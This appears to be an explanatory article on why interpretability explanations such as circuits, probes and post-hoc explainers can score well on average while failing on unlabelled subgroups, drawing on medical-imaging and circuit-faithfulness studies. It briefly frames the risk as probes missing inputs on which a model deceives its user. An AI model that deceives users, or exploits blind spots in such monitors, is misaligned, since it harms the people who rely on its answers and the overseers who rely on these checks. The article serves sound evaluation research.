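# Explanations that hold on average but fail on hidden subgroups of inputs

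## Why a good average can hide inputs that an explanation gets wrong

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple calculation. The numbers in between are called activations. Researchers can read every activation and still have no usable account of why the network answered as it did. The field of interpretability tries to provide that account. In this field, an explanation is a claim about what happens inside the network when it handles a certain kind of input.

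Researchers usually judge an explanation by its average score over a test dataset. The average can be high even when the explanation is wrong about a subgroup, meaning a set of inputs that share some property (a topic, a sentence pattern, a type of patient). If nobody has labelled the subgroup, nobody computes its score, so the failure goes unnoticed. This may be tolerable for a lot of everyday work. But in safety work, the subgroup might be the inputs on which a model deceives its user, and the average would then mostly reflect inputs that nobody was worried about.

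### Circuits, probes and feature descriptions

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the people who found it, carries out a given task. The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues published a circuit of attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that they said produces this answer.

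A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property such as truth or deception. For example, they could record the activations while a model processes "Paris is the capital of Italy" and train the probe to output the probability that the sentence is false.

Feature descriptions depend on a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to represent a model's activations using a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature. A person or, often, another language model examines inputs that activate the feature and writes a short label, such as "clauses in legal contracts", which serves as the explanation.

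Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's output and observing what changes. For example, if they replace an attention head's output with the one it produced on a sentence with different names, and the model still answers "Mary", the answer did not depend on that head. The replacement can also be zero or an average over many inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that an average or a value from a similar input removes only the information that varies across the dataset, whereas a zero removes everything the component carried.

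Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reproduces what the model itself does. For a circuit, it is the share of the model's behaviour that remains after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) calculate it for the John-and-Mary circuit in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The full model scores the right name 3.484 points above the wrong one and the circuit alone scores it 3.119 points above, which gives a faithfulness of 0.895, where 1 is a perfect match. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) report in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that researchers usually keep the smallest circuit that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more.

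Researchers have not agreed on a single measure of faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations that pick out the parts of an input behind one output. A researcher can keep only the chosen words and check that the prediction remains, or delete them and check that it no longer holds. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so a claim that an explanation fails on some subgroup always needs to include the measure used. Their definition of faithfulness also concerns the model's behaviour "for a particular input". Averaging over a dataset is a further step, and it hides the inputs that an explanation gets wrong.

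### The chest-drain case

The worry about subgroups predates most of this research, and its standard example comes from medicine. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUROC for collapsed lung was 0.87, which closely matched the published result the model was meant to reproduce. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, and 0.5 is chance.

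A radiologist then looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. Oakden-Rayner labelled the test films by whether the patient had a drain, and the AUROC was 0.94 for patients with one and 0.77 for patients without. When the model flagged a film, it was right 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% for those without. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually benign, so the model did worse on the patients who most needed it. The overall figure hid this because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had drains.

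The overall AUROC is not quite the weighted average of the two subgroup AUROCs. If both subgroups had been compared with the same disease-free films, the overall value would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues do not say which disease-free films they compared with each subgroup, but presumably these differed too. Anyone who reports a detector's AUROC by subgroup should state which negatives were used.

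They used the term hidden stratification for cases where a dataset contains unlabelled subgroups on which results differ from the overall result. They proposed four causes, which are rarity, poor labels, subtle signs and spurious cues. The longer conference version, by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) under the same title, tests the first two on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 20 broad classes of five subclasses each. When the researchers removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data, accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.65 on marine mammals as a whole and from 0.78 to 0.64 on dolphins. In a separate run, they gave a quarter of the mountain pictures a random wrong label, and accuracy fell by 5 points on the broad class and 17 points on mountains.

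The evidence on subtle signs comes from a hip-fracture model that caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones, which amounts to about four misses among 38 patients. The drain is the example of a spurious cue, because it occurs with the disease in the data but isn't part of it. A model can still do well on a rare subgroup. In a set of limb X-rays, films showing metal implants made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, but the AUROC for them was 0.98 because metal is easy to see. Degenerative joint disease, with subtle signs and poor labels, made up 43% of the abnormal cases and had an AUROC of 0.76.

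Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also set out three ways of measuring the effect:

- In schema completion, experts list the subgroups in advance and label the test data accordingly. This gives clean numbers for everything on the list and no protection against what the experts left off it.
- In error auditing, a person reads through the model's mistakes and looks for a pattern. The drain problem came to light this way. It takes less labour than labelling everything, but the auditor has to recognise the pattern, and a rare subgroup may supply too few mistakes to form one.
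- In algorithmic measurement, software groups the inputs and flags groups with high error rates. A simple clustering method partly recovered the drain split and found nothing useful in the limb X-rays.

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) later looked for the same failure in a different model, a commercial system tested on 2,557 chest studies, and did not find it (*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*). The system's AUROC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. For tension pneumothorax, a form that displaces the organs in the middle of the chest, it was 0.997 and 0.998. The developers had trained the system on 124 separately labelled findings, including drains, and Seah and colleagues credit the result to that. The largest drop, to 0.968, came on patients who were not upright, the only subgroup tested that was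 missing from the 124 labels. This is circumstantial support for their explanation, but collapsed lungs are also harder to see in patients lying down.

The result deserves some caution because the no-drain subgroup held only 65 simple and 39 tension cases, the test films came from the same population as the training films, and most of the authors worked for the company that sells the system, although Oakden-Rayner, a co-author, had no interest to declare. The result suggests that hidden stratification is avoidable, at least for subgroups that somebody thought to label, but the problem has not gone away in general. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, found that its models missed more abnormalities when the sign was architectural distortion, even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. The adjustment matters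 because subgroups overlap, so a gap that seems to come from one property may come from another.

### A wrong answer and a wrong explanation

The argument also applies outside medicine, and the four causes carry over fairly easily to explanations. Researchers find a circuit by averaging over example prompts, so a rare kind of prompt has little influence on which components they keep. A probe inherits the errors in its training labels. If most of the lies in its training set share a telltale phrase, the probe can rely on that phrase, much as a medical model can rely on a chest drain instead of signs of the disease.

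*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) offers a hint of such a subgroup. It compared the John-and-Mary circuit with the full model to find the inputs where they differ most. The difference on the worst inputs was far larger than average, and some of these inputs showed that the circuit did badly in romantic contexts. Few people would probably think to list that subgroup in advance.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared a model's output with the truth about the patient, but testing an explanation means comparing it with the model, which may itself be right or wrong. Finding that the model errs on a subgroup is therefore different from finding that the explanation misdescribes the model there. Either problem can occur without the other, and a subgroup can also have both or neither.

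On the ordinary John-and-Mary prompts, GPT-2 small gives the right name, and the circuit reproduces most of the model's preference for it.

Nainani and colleagues describe a case where the model answers correctly but the explanation is wrong. The published account of the circuit has three steps: find all the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They added "Mary was happy" to the prompt, between the clause about going to the store and the clause about giving the drink. Both names then occur twice, so these steps leave no name to output. GPT-2 small still favours "Mary" over "John" with a probability of about 89%. The circuit on its own also picks "Mary", but by 1.285 times the full model's margin, or 2.586 times with a third mention of Mary. Nainani and colleagues traced this excess to the ablation used to test the circuit. Ablation cuts the routes by which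 the repeated "Mary" would reach the heads that detect repeats, so those heads register only the repeated "John", which gives the circuit a shortcut to the right answer that the full model does not have.

The X-ray model shows how an explanation can be right where the model is wrong. Suppose an analyst explains the model as largely a drain detector. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. If the explanation is true, it correctly describes the model on untreated patients, where the model fails, and the analyst could have used it to predict the misses.

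Suppose the analyst looks at one of the missed films and concludes instead that the model relied on the thin line at the lung's edge, which was too faint to detect. Then the model and the explanation are both wrong. Shanklin and colleagues warn that an unfaithful explanation of an error can lead developers to fix the wrong thing. Here, a developer would seek sharper images and leave the drain shortcut in place.

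A probe's errors are easy to confuse with the model's, because people normally score probes against facts about the world. Suppose a probe is meant to detect whether a model treats a statement as true, and the model wrongly treats a false statement as true. If the probe outputs "true", it has described the model correctly, but an accuracy score counts that as a mistake. A good probe could therefore look bad on a subgroup full of common misconceptions. In principle, a probe that picks up on wording can also match the facts on a subgroup where the model's own representation does not. Because the model's errors and the explanation's errors are different, searching for subgroups where the model gives wrong answers will not by itself find the subgroups where an explanation fails. GPT-2 small answered the prompts with the extra "Mary" well, so a search for its errors would not have found them.

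### How little a bad subgroup moves the mean

An explanation tested on 1,000 inputs might have a faithfulness of 0.95 on 950 of them and 0.10, which is close to useless, on the other 50. Its mean faithfulness would be (950 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.10) / 1,000, or about 0.91.

In general, let *p* be the subgroup's share of the inputs, *s* its score and *r* the score on the rest. The mean is *r* − *p*(*r* − *s*). The difference *r* − *s* is a fidelity gap, and it reaches the mean only after multiplication by the subgroup's share. Here a gap of 0.85 lowers the mean by about 0.04. With the same two scores and a subgroup of varying size, the mean behaves like this:

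| Subgroup inputs out of 1,000 | Mean faithfulness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.949 |
| 10 | 0.942 |
| 50 | 0.908 |
| 150 | 0.823 |
| 200 | 0.780 |

Only the last row fails a pass mark of 0.80. The mean stays at or above the pass mark *T* as long as *p* is no larger than (*r* − *T*)/(*r* − *s*). If the explanation is worthless on the subgroup, so that *s* is zero, then with *r* at 0.95 and *T* at 0.80 this limit is 0.15/0.95, or nearly 16%. So 157 of the 1,000 inputs could score zero and the explanation would still pass. If the dangerous inputs are one in a thousand, they change the mean only in the third decimal place, which is too little to distinguish from sampling noise.

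If no score can exceed 1, a mean of 0.91 guarantees that at most 9% of inputs score zero. Circuit scores can exceed 1, so more than 9% of inputs can score zero with the same mean.

The mean also depends on the mix of inputs in the test set, which may differ greatly from the mix in use. Four in five of the collapsed lung cases in the X-ray data had drains because hospitals keep taking X-rays of patients after treating them. A clinic looking for new cases sees almost none of those patients, so the relevant number for it is 0.77, the score on cases without drains.

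The simplest way an average can mislead is when a large group of inputs outweighs a small one, but high and low scores can also cancel out. A circuit that scores 1.6 on half the inputs and 0.4 on the other half averages exactly 1.0, a perfect score, even though it doesn't match the model on any input. Miller and colleagues found scores both above 100% and below 0% for the John-and-Mary circuit, and concluded that it was faithful on average but not on many single prompts.

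Adding inputs on which an explanation fails can even improve its average score, as figures from Nainani and colleagues show. They designed their prompts with the extra "Mary" to make the explanation fail. On the ordinary prompts alone, the ratio of the circuit's average lead for the right name to the full model's is 0.895, where 1 is ideal. In a half-and-half mix of the two kinds of prompt, the circuit's average lead would be 2.92 points and the full model's 2.80, giving a ratio of 1.04, which is closer to 1.

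Averaging each input's distance from 1, instead of the scores themselves, keeps scores above and below 1 from canceling out. In the 1.6-and-0.4 example, the average distance is 0.6, an obvious failure. However, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that the most extreme scores on single inputs tend to occur where the model's own preference, the ratio's denominator, is close to zero. An average of distances would give those inputs a lot of weight.

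The last way is harder to catch because every input can score well. If a model handles half of a dataset by one mechanism and half by another, a single circuit can contain the parts of both and do well throughout. Rai and colleagues deliberately produced such a circuit from a mixture of two unrelated tasks, and it was about as faithful to each task as a circuit made for that task alone. Anyone who takes such a circuit for a single mechanism misunderstands how the model handles every input, and checking the scores input by input would not reveal the mistake. Comparing the parts of circuits from different subgroups is not enough to show whether the mechanisms differ either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for a copying task from prompts with common words and prompts with rare words. The circuits contained different connections, but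 each worked about as well on the other's prompts, and the tests gave no reliable sign that the model was computing anything different.

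## Scoring a circuit input by input

To check an explanation for bad subgroups, an auditor first needs a score for every input, and can then sort and group the scores. Scoring each input takes some care with circuits, because the usual faithfulness score is a ratio of two dataset averages and can be adapted to a single input in several ways.

Rai and colleagues give the standard formula:

*f* = (*m*(C) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(G) − *m*(∅))

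Here *m* is a measure of behaviour, averaged over the test prompts. G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the fully ablated model. Rai and colleagues use the logit difference for *m*, which is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a word before it converts the scores into probabilities. The denominator is then the model's effect, which is how much of its preference for the right answer disappears under full ablation. The numerator is the part of that effect that the circuit keeps. Some researchers leave out *m*(∅), as in the 0.895 score for the John-and-Mary circuit.

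### A subgroup's weight in the standard score

Suppose that a subgroup makes up a share *p* of the prompts, that the model's average effect on it is *b*, and that the circuit's score on it alone is *s*. On the other prompts the average effect is *B* and the score is *r*. The circuit keeps an average effect of *sb* on the subgroup and *rB* on the rest, so its score on the whole dataset is

*f* = (*p* · *sb* + (1 − *p*) · *rB*) / (*p* · *b* + (1 − *p*) · *B*)

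This is a weighted mean of *s* and *r*, in which the subgroup's weight is

*w* = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*B*)

With more subgroups, each one's weight is its share times its effect, divided by the sum of those products over all subgroups. The overall score is *r* − *w*(*r* − *s*), which is the formula for a plain mean with *w* in place of *p*. A rare subgroup therefore counts for less than its share if the model's effect on it is small.

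If a subgroup makes up 5% of the prompts and has an effect of 1, while the other prompts have an effect of 4, the subgroup's weight is 0.05 / (0.05 + 3.80), or about 1.3%. If the circuit scores 0.95 on the other prompts and zero on the subgroup, the overall score is 0.938, whereas a plain mean would be 0.903.

A subgroup can be important even when the effect on it is small. If a model is only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous request than to comply, its logit difference on that request is small, but a safety team may most want to know how the model produces its response to prompts like this.

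The effect, and therefore the weight, can also be negative if the full model favours the right answer less than the fully ablated model does. With an effect of −1 on the subgroup in the example, the overall score is 0.963, which is higher than the circuit's score on either part of the data. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) avoids most such cases by using only prompts that the model answers correctly. However, this excludes any subgroup on which the model fails, and an explanation should cover the model's errors too.

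Rai and colleagues' results seem to include a real case of uneven weights. They found a circuit in GPT-2 small using John-and-Mary prompts in both name orders. It scored 0.40 on prompts that name the recipient first, 0.76 on prompts that name the giver first, and 0.73 on the two together. Equal weights would have given 0.58. The giver-first prompts seem to have carried about nine tenths of the weight, because they had a larger effect, made up a larger share of the prompts, or both. Miller and colleagues likewise found that the original circuit did consistently better on giver-first prompts, so someone who saw only a pooled score would probably overestimate its performance on recipient-first prompts.

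### Ratios for single inputs

One way to give every input the same weight is to compute the ratio on each input and average the results. Hanna and Mueller (2024) define faithfulness this way in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. They studied sentence openings that allow two readings, such as "After the politician signed the bill", which could continue with a comma or with "was". Their two circuits, made of SAE features from the small model Pythia-70m, scored 0.20 and 3.48. They think the score of 3.48 probably means that the circuit lacks many features that favour the more obvious reading. The score moved slowly towards 1 as they added more features, which supports this explanation. But they had only 24 sentences of each type, and a few inputs with tiny denominators could also have inflated the average.

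Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each John-and-Mary prompt and then averaged the percentages. This gave the circuit a substantially higher score than the ratio of averages did, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

If the full effect is 0.10 and the circuit's effect is 0.06, the score is 0.6. If a slightly different set of prompts lowers the full effect to 0.03 while the circuit's effect stays at 0.06, the score rises to 2.0. If the full effect were 4, the same drop of 0.07 would raise a score of 0.6 only to 0.61.

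Averaging over a whole test set before dividing can still leave a denominator close to zero. One of Rai and colleagues' tasks, entity binding, puts objects in boxes and asks what one of the boxes contains. One variant has two boxes, identified in the prompt by colour. On this variant, the language model Qwen2.5-7B had almost the same average logit difference with and without full ablation, so the denominator was nearly zero. Ablation probably had so little effect because the model answered only 57% of these prompts correctly, little better than picking one of the two objects at random.

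Rai and colleagues also estimated each variant's noise floor, which is how much two scores could differ from resampling the test data alone. They scored the circuit on 2,000 pairs of random resamples of the 200 test prompts and set the floor at the difference that 95% of the pairs stayed within. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the floor for the coloured boxes was about 122 points. For the variants they kept, the median was 5.6 points and the highest 21.9. A circuit found on the coloured boxes scored 0.57 there, and one found on boxes with letters scored 2.49, but the high floor makes the comparison too noisy to interpret, and Rai and colleagues left it out of their analysis. Printing the model's effect next to each subgroup's ratio makes such cases easy to spot.

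Wu and colleagues argue that terrible ratios on small-effect inputs are an artefact of the metric, not a sign of major defects in the circuit. They prefer the ratio of sums, partly because the algorithms that find circuits also add up each connection's scores over all the inputs. That is a good reason to use it for comparing algorithms but a weaker one in an audit, because the ratio of sums gives small-effect inputs almost no weight, so the auditor still doesn't know what the circuit does on them. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits that explain a single prompt, also finds the per-input ratio too unstable outside simple tasks with carefully built prompts, and proposes a different measure.

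### Comparing whole output distributions

Another option is to drop the ratio and compare the full model's output probabilities with the circuit's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the full model gives word *t* the probability *P*(*t*) and the circuit gives it *Q*(*t*), the divergence is

*D* = Σ *P*(*t*) log(*P*(*t*) / *Q*(*t*))

summed over every word in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. If the circuit gives each name 0.5, the divergence is 0.37, using natural logarithms. If the circuit gives "Mary" only 0.01, it is 3.8, and at 0.001 it is 5.9. There is no upper limit.

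Because the divergence is never negative, a circuit's overshoot on some inputs can't cancel its undershoot on others. Computing the divergence doesn't involve dividing by a small effect, and it doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers, which is awkward to use when a prompt has many acceptable continuations. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that the logit difference extends poorly to such tasks, and instead compares the total probability of the right answers with that of the wrong ones. The divergence also detects when a circuit keeps the right gap between "Mary" and "John" but gives some third word a higher probability than either.

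However, a large divergence is hard to interpret. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a study of models' written-out reasoning, found that a KL-based score became unstable when the model was almost certain of its answer. A subgroup of easy prompts might therefore show larger divergences than a subgroup of hard ones for reasons that have little to do with the circuit. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* offers a coarser check of whether the circuit's top word matches the model's. This gives a yes or no on every input, but it counts a near miss the same as a complete breakdown.

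An average of divergences still weights a bad subgroup by its share of the inputs, so a small one has little effect, and it makes sense to look at the upper end of the distribution as well. The 99th percentile is the divergence that 99% of inputs fall below. A bad subgroup with 3% of the inputs will push it up, while one with 0.5% may hardly move it. The maximum responds to a single bad input, but that input may be a freak case. The maximum can also only rise as inputs are added, so maxima from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

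### Averages over tokens

Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the output has more than one token, the score for a single input may itself be an average over those tokens, so we can also examine the scores for individual tokens.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small model to edit strings of symbols and found a circuit for each of ten operations. "Copy" returns the string unchanged and "swap" exchanges its first and last symbols, so their outputs agree on everything in the middle. Mondorf and colleagues considered the KL divergence unsuitable for comparing tasks because it has no upper limit, so they used a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They scaled it to lie between 0 and 1 and subtracted it from 1, so that 1 is a perfect match.

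They then ran the copy circuit on swap prompts. It scored 0.64 over all tokens but only 0.01 on the tokens where copy and swap have different right answers. The average would be 0.64 if those tokens made up about 36% of the output and the circuit matched the model perfectly on the rest. The circuit was still copying, and most of its apparent success came from tokens where copying happens to be correct.

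This isn't a failed explanation, because nobody had claimed that the copy circuit explains swapping. The test may also have encouraged copying, since Mondorf and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages from copy prompts. The numbers still show how much an average over tokens can hide. In an answer of 100 tokens where one word, such as "not", decides the meaning, a circuit could match the other 99 exactly, miss that word completely and score 0.99.

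### Three published circuits and a million pairs of prompts

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* examines both averages and extremes for three published circuits. Two are from GPT-2 small. One is the John-and-Mary circuit, and the other handles prompts such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where the next two digits should be greater than 94. The third, the docstring circuit, is from a four-layer model and predicts which of a Python function's parameters comes next, given the start of the function's documentation.

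For each task, the researchers took 1,000 test prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts, which supply the activations for everything outside the circuit. They computed the KL divergence for all one million combinations. The combinations share prompts, so they amount to far fewer than a million independent tests, which matters for the sample-size formula the paper derives. In another run, they used only replacement prompts that matched the test prompt as the original tests of the circuits had required. The two prompts had to share the place and object for John-and-Mary; the event and century for greater-than; and all text except parameter names for docstring.

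| Circuit | Replacement prompts | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John-and-Mary | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| John-and-Mary | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

When any replacement prompt was allowed, the worst John-and-Mary case was 5.6 standard deviations above the mean. In the prompt for that case, Tiffany and Sean go to the house, and Sean gives a basketball to someone. GPT-2 small continued with "Tiffany", but the circuit's top choice was "them".

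Six of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and the other four involved a basketball. The dataset has eight objects, so about two or three of the ten would be expected to involve a kiss or a necklace by chance. When the researchers grouped all the combinations by object, scores at the extreme percentiles were again especially bad for kisses and necklaces, but also for some other objects and some pairings of object and place. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active in romantic ones, but they had not found a mechanism.

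The same ten cases fit another description equally well. In every one, a man gives something to a woman and the replacement prompt appears to contain only men's names. In the matched run, seven of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, but the givers and recipients were men and women in various combinations, so the romantic objects look like the more reliable pattern. Ten cases are weak evidence for either, though, and an auditor should test any pattern found in a list of worst inputs on fresh prompts.

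The docstring failures depended mostly on the replacement prompt. Seven of the ten worst cases used the same one, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word wasn't in the test prompt. The researchers thought this suggests that components outside the circuit matter a lot, perhaps only on certain inputs. They could not statistically confirm any pattern among the docstring prompts on which the circuit did badly.

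The greater-than circuit held up best. Even in its ten worst cases, its top answer matched the model's, and nearly all of its top three answers were acceptable.

### How much of a bad score comes from the ablation

Matching the replacement prompts cut the John-and-Mary mean from 5.15 to 0.59, although the circuit was the same in both runs. This supports the objection that a bad score may reflect the ablation more than the circuit. The researchers defend unrestricted pairing because the published explanation involves only the names, so changing the place or the object should do no harm. That is a reasonable test of the explanation as people usually state it in words, but it is stricter than the test the circuit's discoverers used. The circuit may still be a good account of the narrower task they had in mind. However, the objection doesn't account for the worst cases. With matched prompts,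 the maximum was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, and the circuit often confidently repeated the giver's name.

The greater-than results make the objection look stronger. With unrestricted pairing, the worst cases combined late years such as 1694 with replacement years ending in 01. The paper attributes this to the fact that a late year leaves few acceptable answers and an early one leaves nearly all of them, so the two distributions are bound to be far apart. But the replacement years also ended in 01 in the matched run, where the divergence never went above 0.60 and the worst prompts had years such as 1520 and 1580. The gap between late and early years therefore can't be the whole explanation. Changing the event and the century must have caused much of the divergence, and neither should matter for choosing a number greater than 94.

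Miller and colleagues studied more broadly how the ablation affects the score. They list six choices that researchers must make, including what to replace, what to replace it with, and at which positions in the text. Seven earlier studies had each made a different combination of choices. The original John-and-Mary test gave a score of 87%. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Using activations from another prompt instead of an average lowered it, as did ablating at every position instead of following the positions that the circuit specifies. The version that they think best represents the original claim, which uses individual connections at specified positions, had a median score well over 100%.

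The choice of ablation also changes the baseline, *m*(∅). In a task where a model has to recall which of three sports an athlete plays, replacing all activations with their averages leaves the model right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. Replacing them with activations from another prompt lowers accuracy to zero, because the athlete in that prompt always plays a different sport and the model gives that sport as its answer.

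Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation is simply correct, because "the ablation partly determines the task." They show this with a tiny model built from a known program, which reads a string of letters and outputs the proportion of x's so far. One of the model's connections carries only the letters' positions, which are the same for every input. If researchers replace its activations with those from another input, the position information is preserved and the circuit works without the connection. If they replace the activations with zeros, that information is lost and the circuit needs the connection. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

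A fidelity gap between subgroups therefore depends on both the circuit and the ablation. Both subgroups need the same ablation, but that may not make the comparison fair. For example, replacing activations with an average taken mostly over common prompts could disrupt the model more on rare prompts than on common ones. Repeating the comparison with a different ablation is a sensible check. If the gap remains, the circuit is more likely to be at fault, and if it disappears or changes sign, the ablation probably produced it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does a check of this sort by repeating its main experiments with averages in place of zeros. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tries to make the choice of ablation less arbitrary by using the constant that reduces the model's performance least, and compares the results with those from averages and resampled activations.

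Other recent work suggests that the size of the score is not the only problem. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that most studies keep all the outgoing connections of each chosen component, which can make a circuit look better than it is because information can travel along connections that were not selected. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size that the same search method produced from different random starts, and found that the more faithful circuit sometimes performed worse on held-out prompts. Changing the ablation changed which circuits looked better. In one set of pairs that faithfulness ranked wrongly under zero ablation, the more faithful circuit's held-out performance was an average of 11.75 percentage points lower.

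## Testing on subgroups named in advance

Once every input has a score, the simplest check is to list the subgroups that might matter, label the test inputs to match, and compute a score for each subgroup. The auditor should report all of these scores next to the average and point out the worst one. The auditor should also report the number of inputs in each subgroup and, if the explanation is a circuit, the size of the model's effect.

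### The first tests, on tabular classifiers

Researchers first ran this check on explanations of tabular classifiers, which make a yes-or-no prediction from a row of a table, such as a loan applicant's age, income and job. These were post-hoc explanations, which are simpler models fitted to imitate a finished classifier. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested four methods. LIME makes small changes to one person's data, records how the classifier responds, and fits a linear model to the results. SHAP divides a single prediction into a contribution from each variable. The other two, a generalised additive model (GAM) and a small decision tree, imitate the classifier across the whole dataset.

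The fidelity of an explanation model *E* to a classifier *B* on *N* people is

*F* = (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*B*(*x*), *E*(*x*))

where *L* measures agreement. If *L* is accuracy, *F* is the share of people for whom *E* and *B* give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Balagopalan and colleagues then define two fidelity gaps. The maximum gap from average is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity of the worst group:

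Δ = max (*F* − *F*ⱼ), taken over all groups *j*

The mean gap between groups is the average difference over all pairs of the *G* groups:

Δ(group) = 2 / (*G*(*G* − 1)) · Σ |*F*ₖ − *F*ⱼ|

Suppose three groups make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the data and have fidelities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. The overall fidelity is 0.915, so the maximum gap from average is 0.215. The differences between pairs of groups are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.20, so the mean gap is 0.167. The mean gap ignores group sizes, and it can be small even if one group out of many has very low fidelity.

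Balagopalan and colleagues used four datasets, in which the classifier had to predict a person's income, success in the US bar exam, death in intensive care or re-offending. They compared groups by sex or race, and summed up the results as gaps of up to 7% between groups, with some groups up to 21% below average. The 21% is a gap in accuracy, from LIME explanations of a neural network on the bar exam data, which has five racial groups. The 7% is a gap in AUROC, also from LIME on the bar exam data, though one decision tree reached 8.1%. The largest accuracy gap between groups was 20.6 points, between men and women in the income data, but the AUROC gap in that case was only 3.0 points. LIME probably ranked people of each sex in roughly the right order but put many of them on the wrong side of the cut-off.

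The group with the worst explanations need not be a minority, as the income data also show. With two groups, the worse group's gap from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the better group's share of the data. Here those gaps were 6.9 and 20.6 points, so the better-explained group makes up about a third of the people. The worse-explained group makes up about two thirds, which in this dataset means the men.

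These gaps can mislead anyone who uses the explanation model to judge whether the classifier is fair. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the explanation model misstates the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions by exactly the difference between its average errors on them. If its rate of positive predictions is 5 points too high for women and correct for men, the classifier will look 5 points more favourable to women than it is. The gaps also don't just reflect the classifier's own mistakes. In the intensive-care data, the classifier's AUROC differed by 3.6 points between the sexes, while the decision tree's fidelity to the classifier differed by 8.1.

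*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on three datasets. Besides fidelity, it measured whether similar people got similar explanations (stability), whether repeated runs agreed (consistency) and how many variables each explanation involved (sparsity). Of 162 combinations of method, model, dataset and measure, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference between groups. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the differences are probably real. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the classifier's sensitivity to each variable along a path from a baseline input, had a significant difference in 33% of its combinations, SHAP in 30%, LIME in 11% and MAPLE, another local method, in 4%. On the fidelity measure that works for both neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear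 classifier, seven of the 11 significant differences involved a neural network and four a logistic regression.

SHAP did badly here, although Balagopalan and colleagues had found no fidelity gaps for it when it used every variable. They measured how well an explanation reproduces the prediction, which SHAP does equally well for everyone because its contributions add up to the classifier's output by construction. Dai and colleagues instead added noise to every variable outside the explanation's top five and measured how far the prediction moved. An explanation's contributions can add up correctly even if it ranks the wrong variables highest. A difference in sparsity is harder to interpret, because the classifier may use more variables for one group than for another.

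*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested what causes these gaps by using LIME on simulated data and changing one property at a time. The largest gap, 27.6 points, came when the variables were related to the outcome differently in the two groups and the classifier was a neural network that was not given each person's group. With logistic regression, the gap in that experiment stayed below 1 point. When the training data covered only part of the range of values that a group had in the test data, the gap reached 4.5 points. Cutting a group's share of the training data to as little as 5% produced a gap of at most 1.6 points, as did hiding a relevant variable from the classifier.

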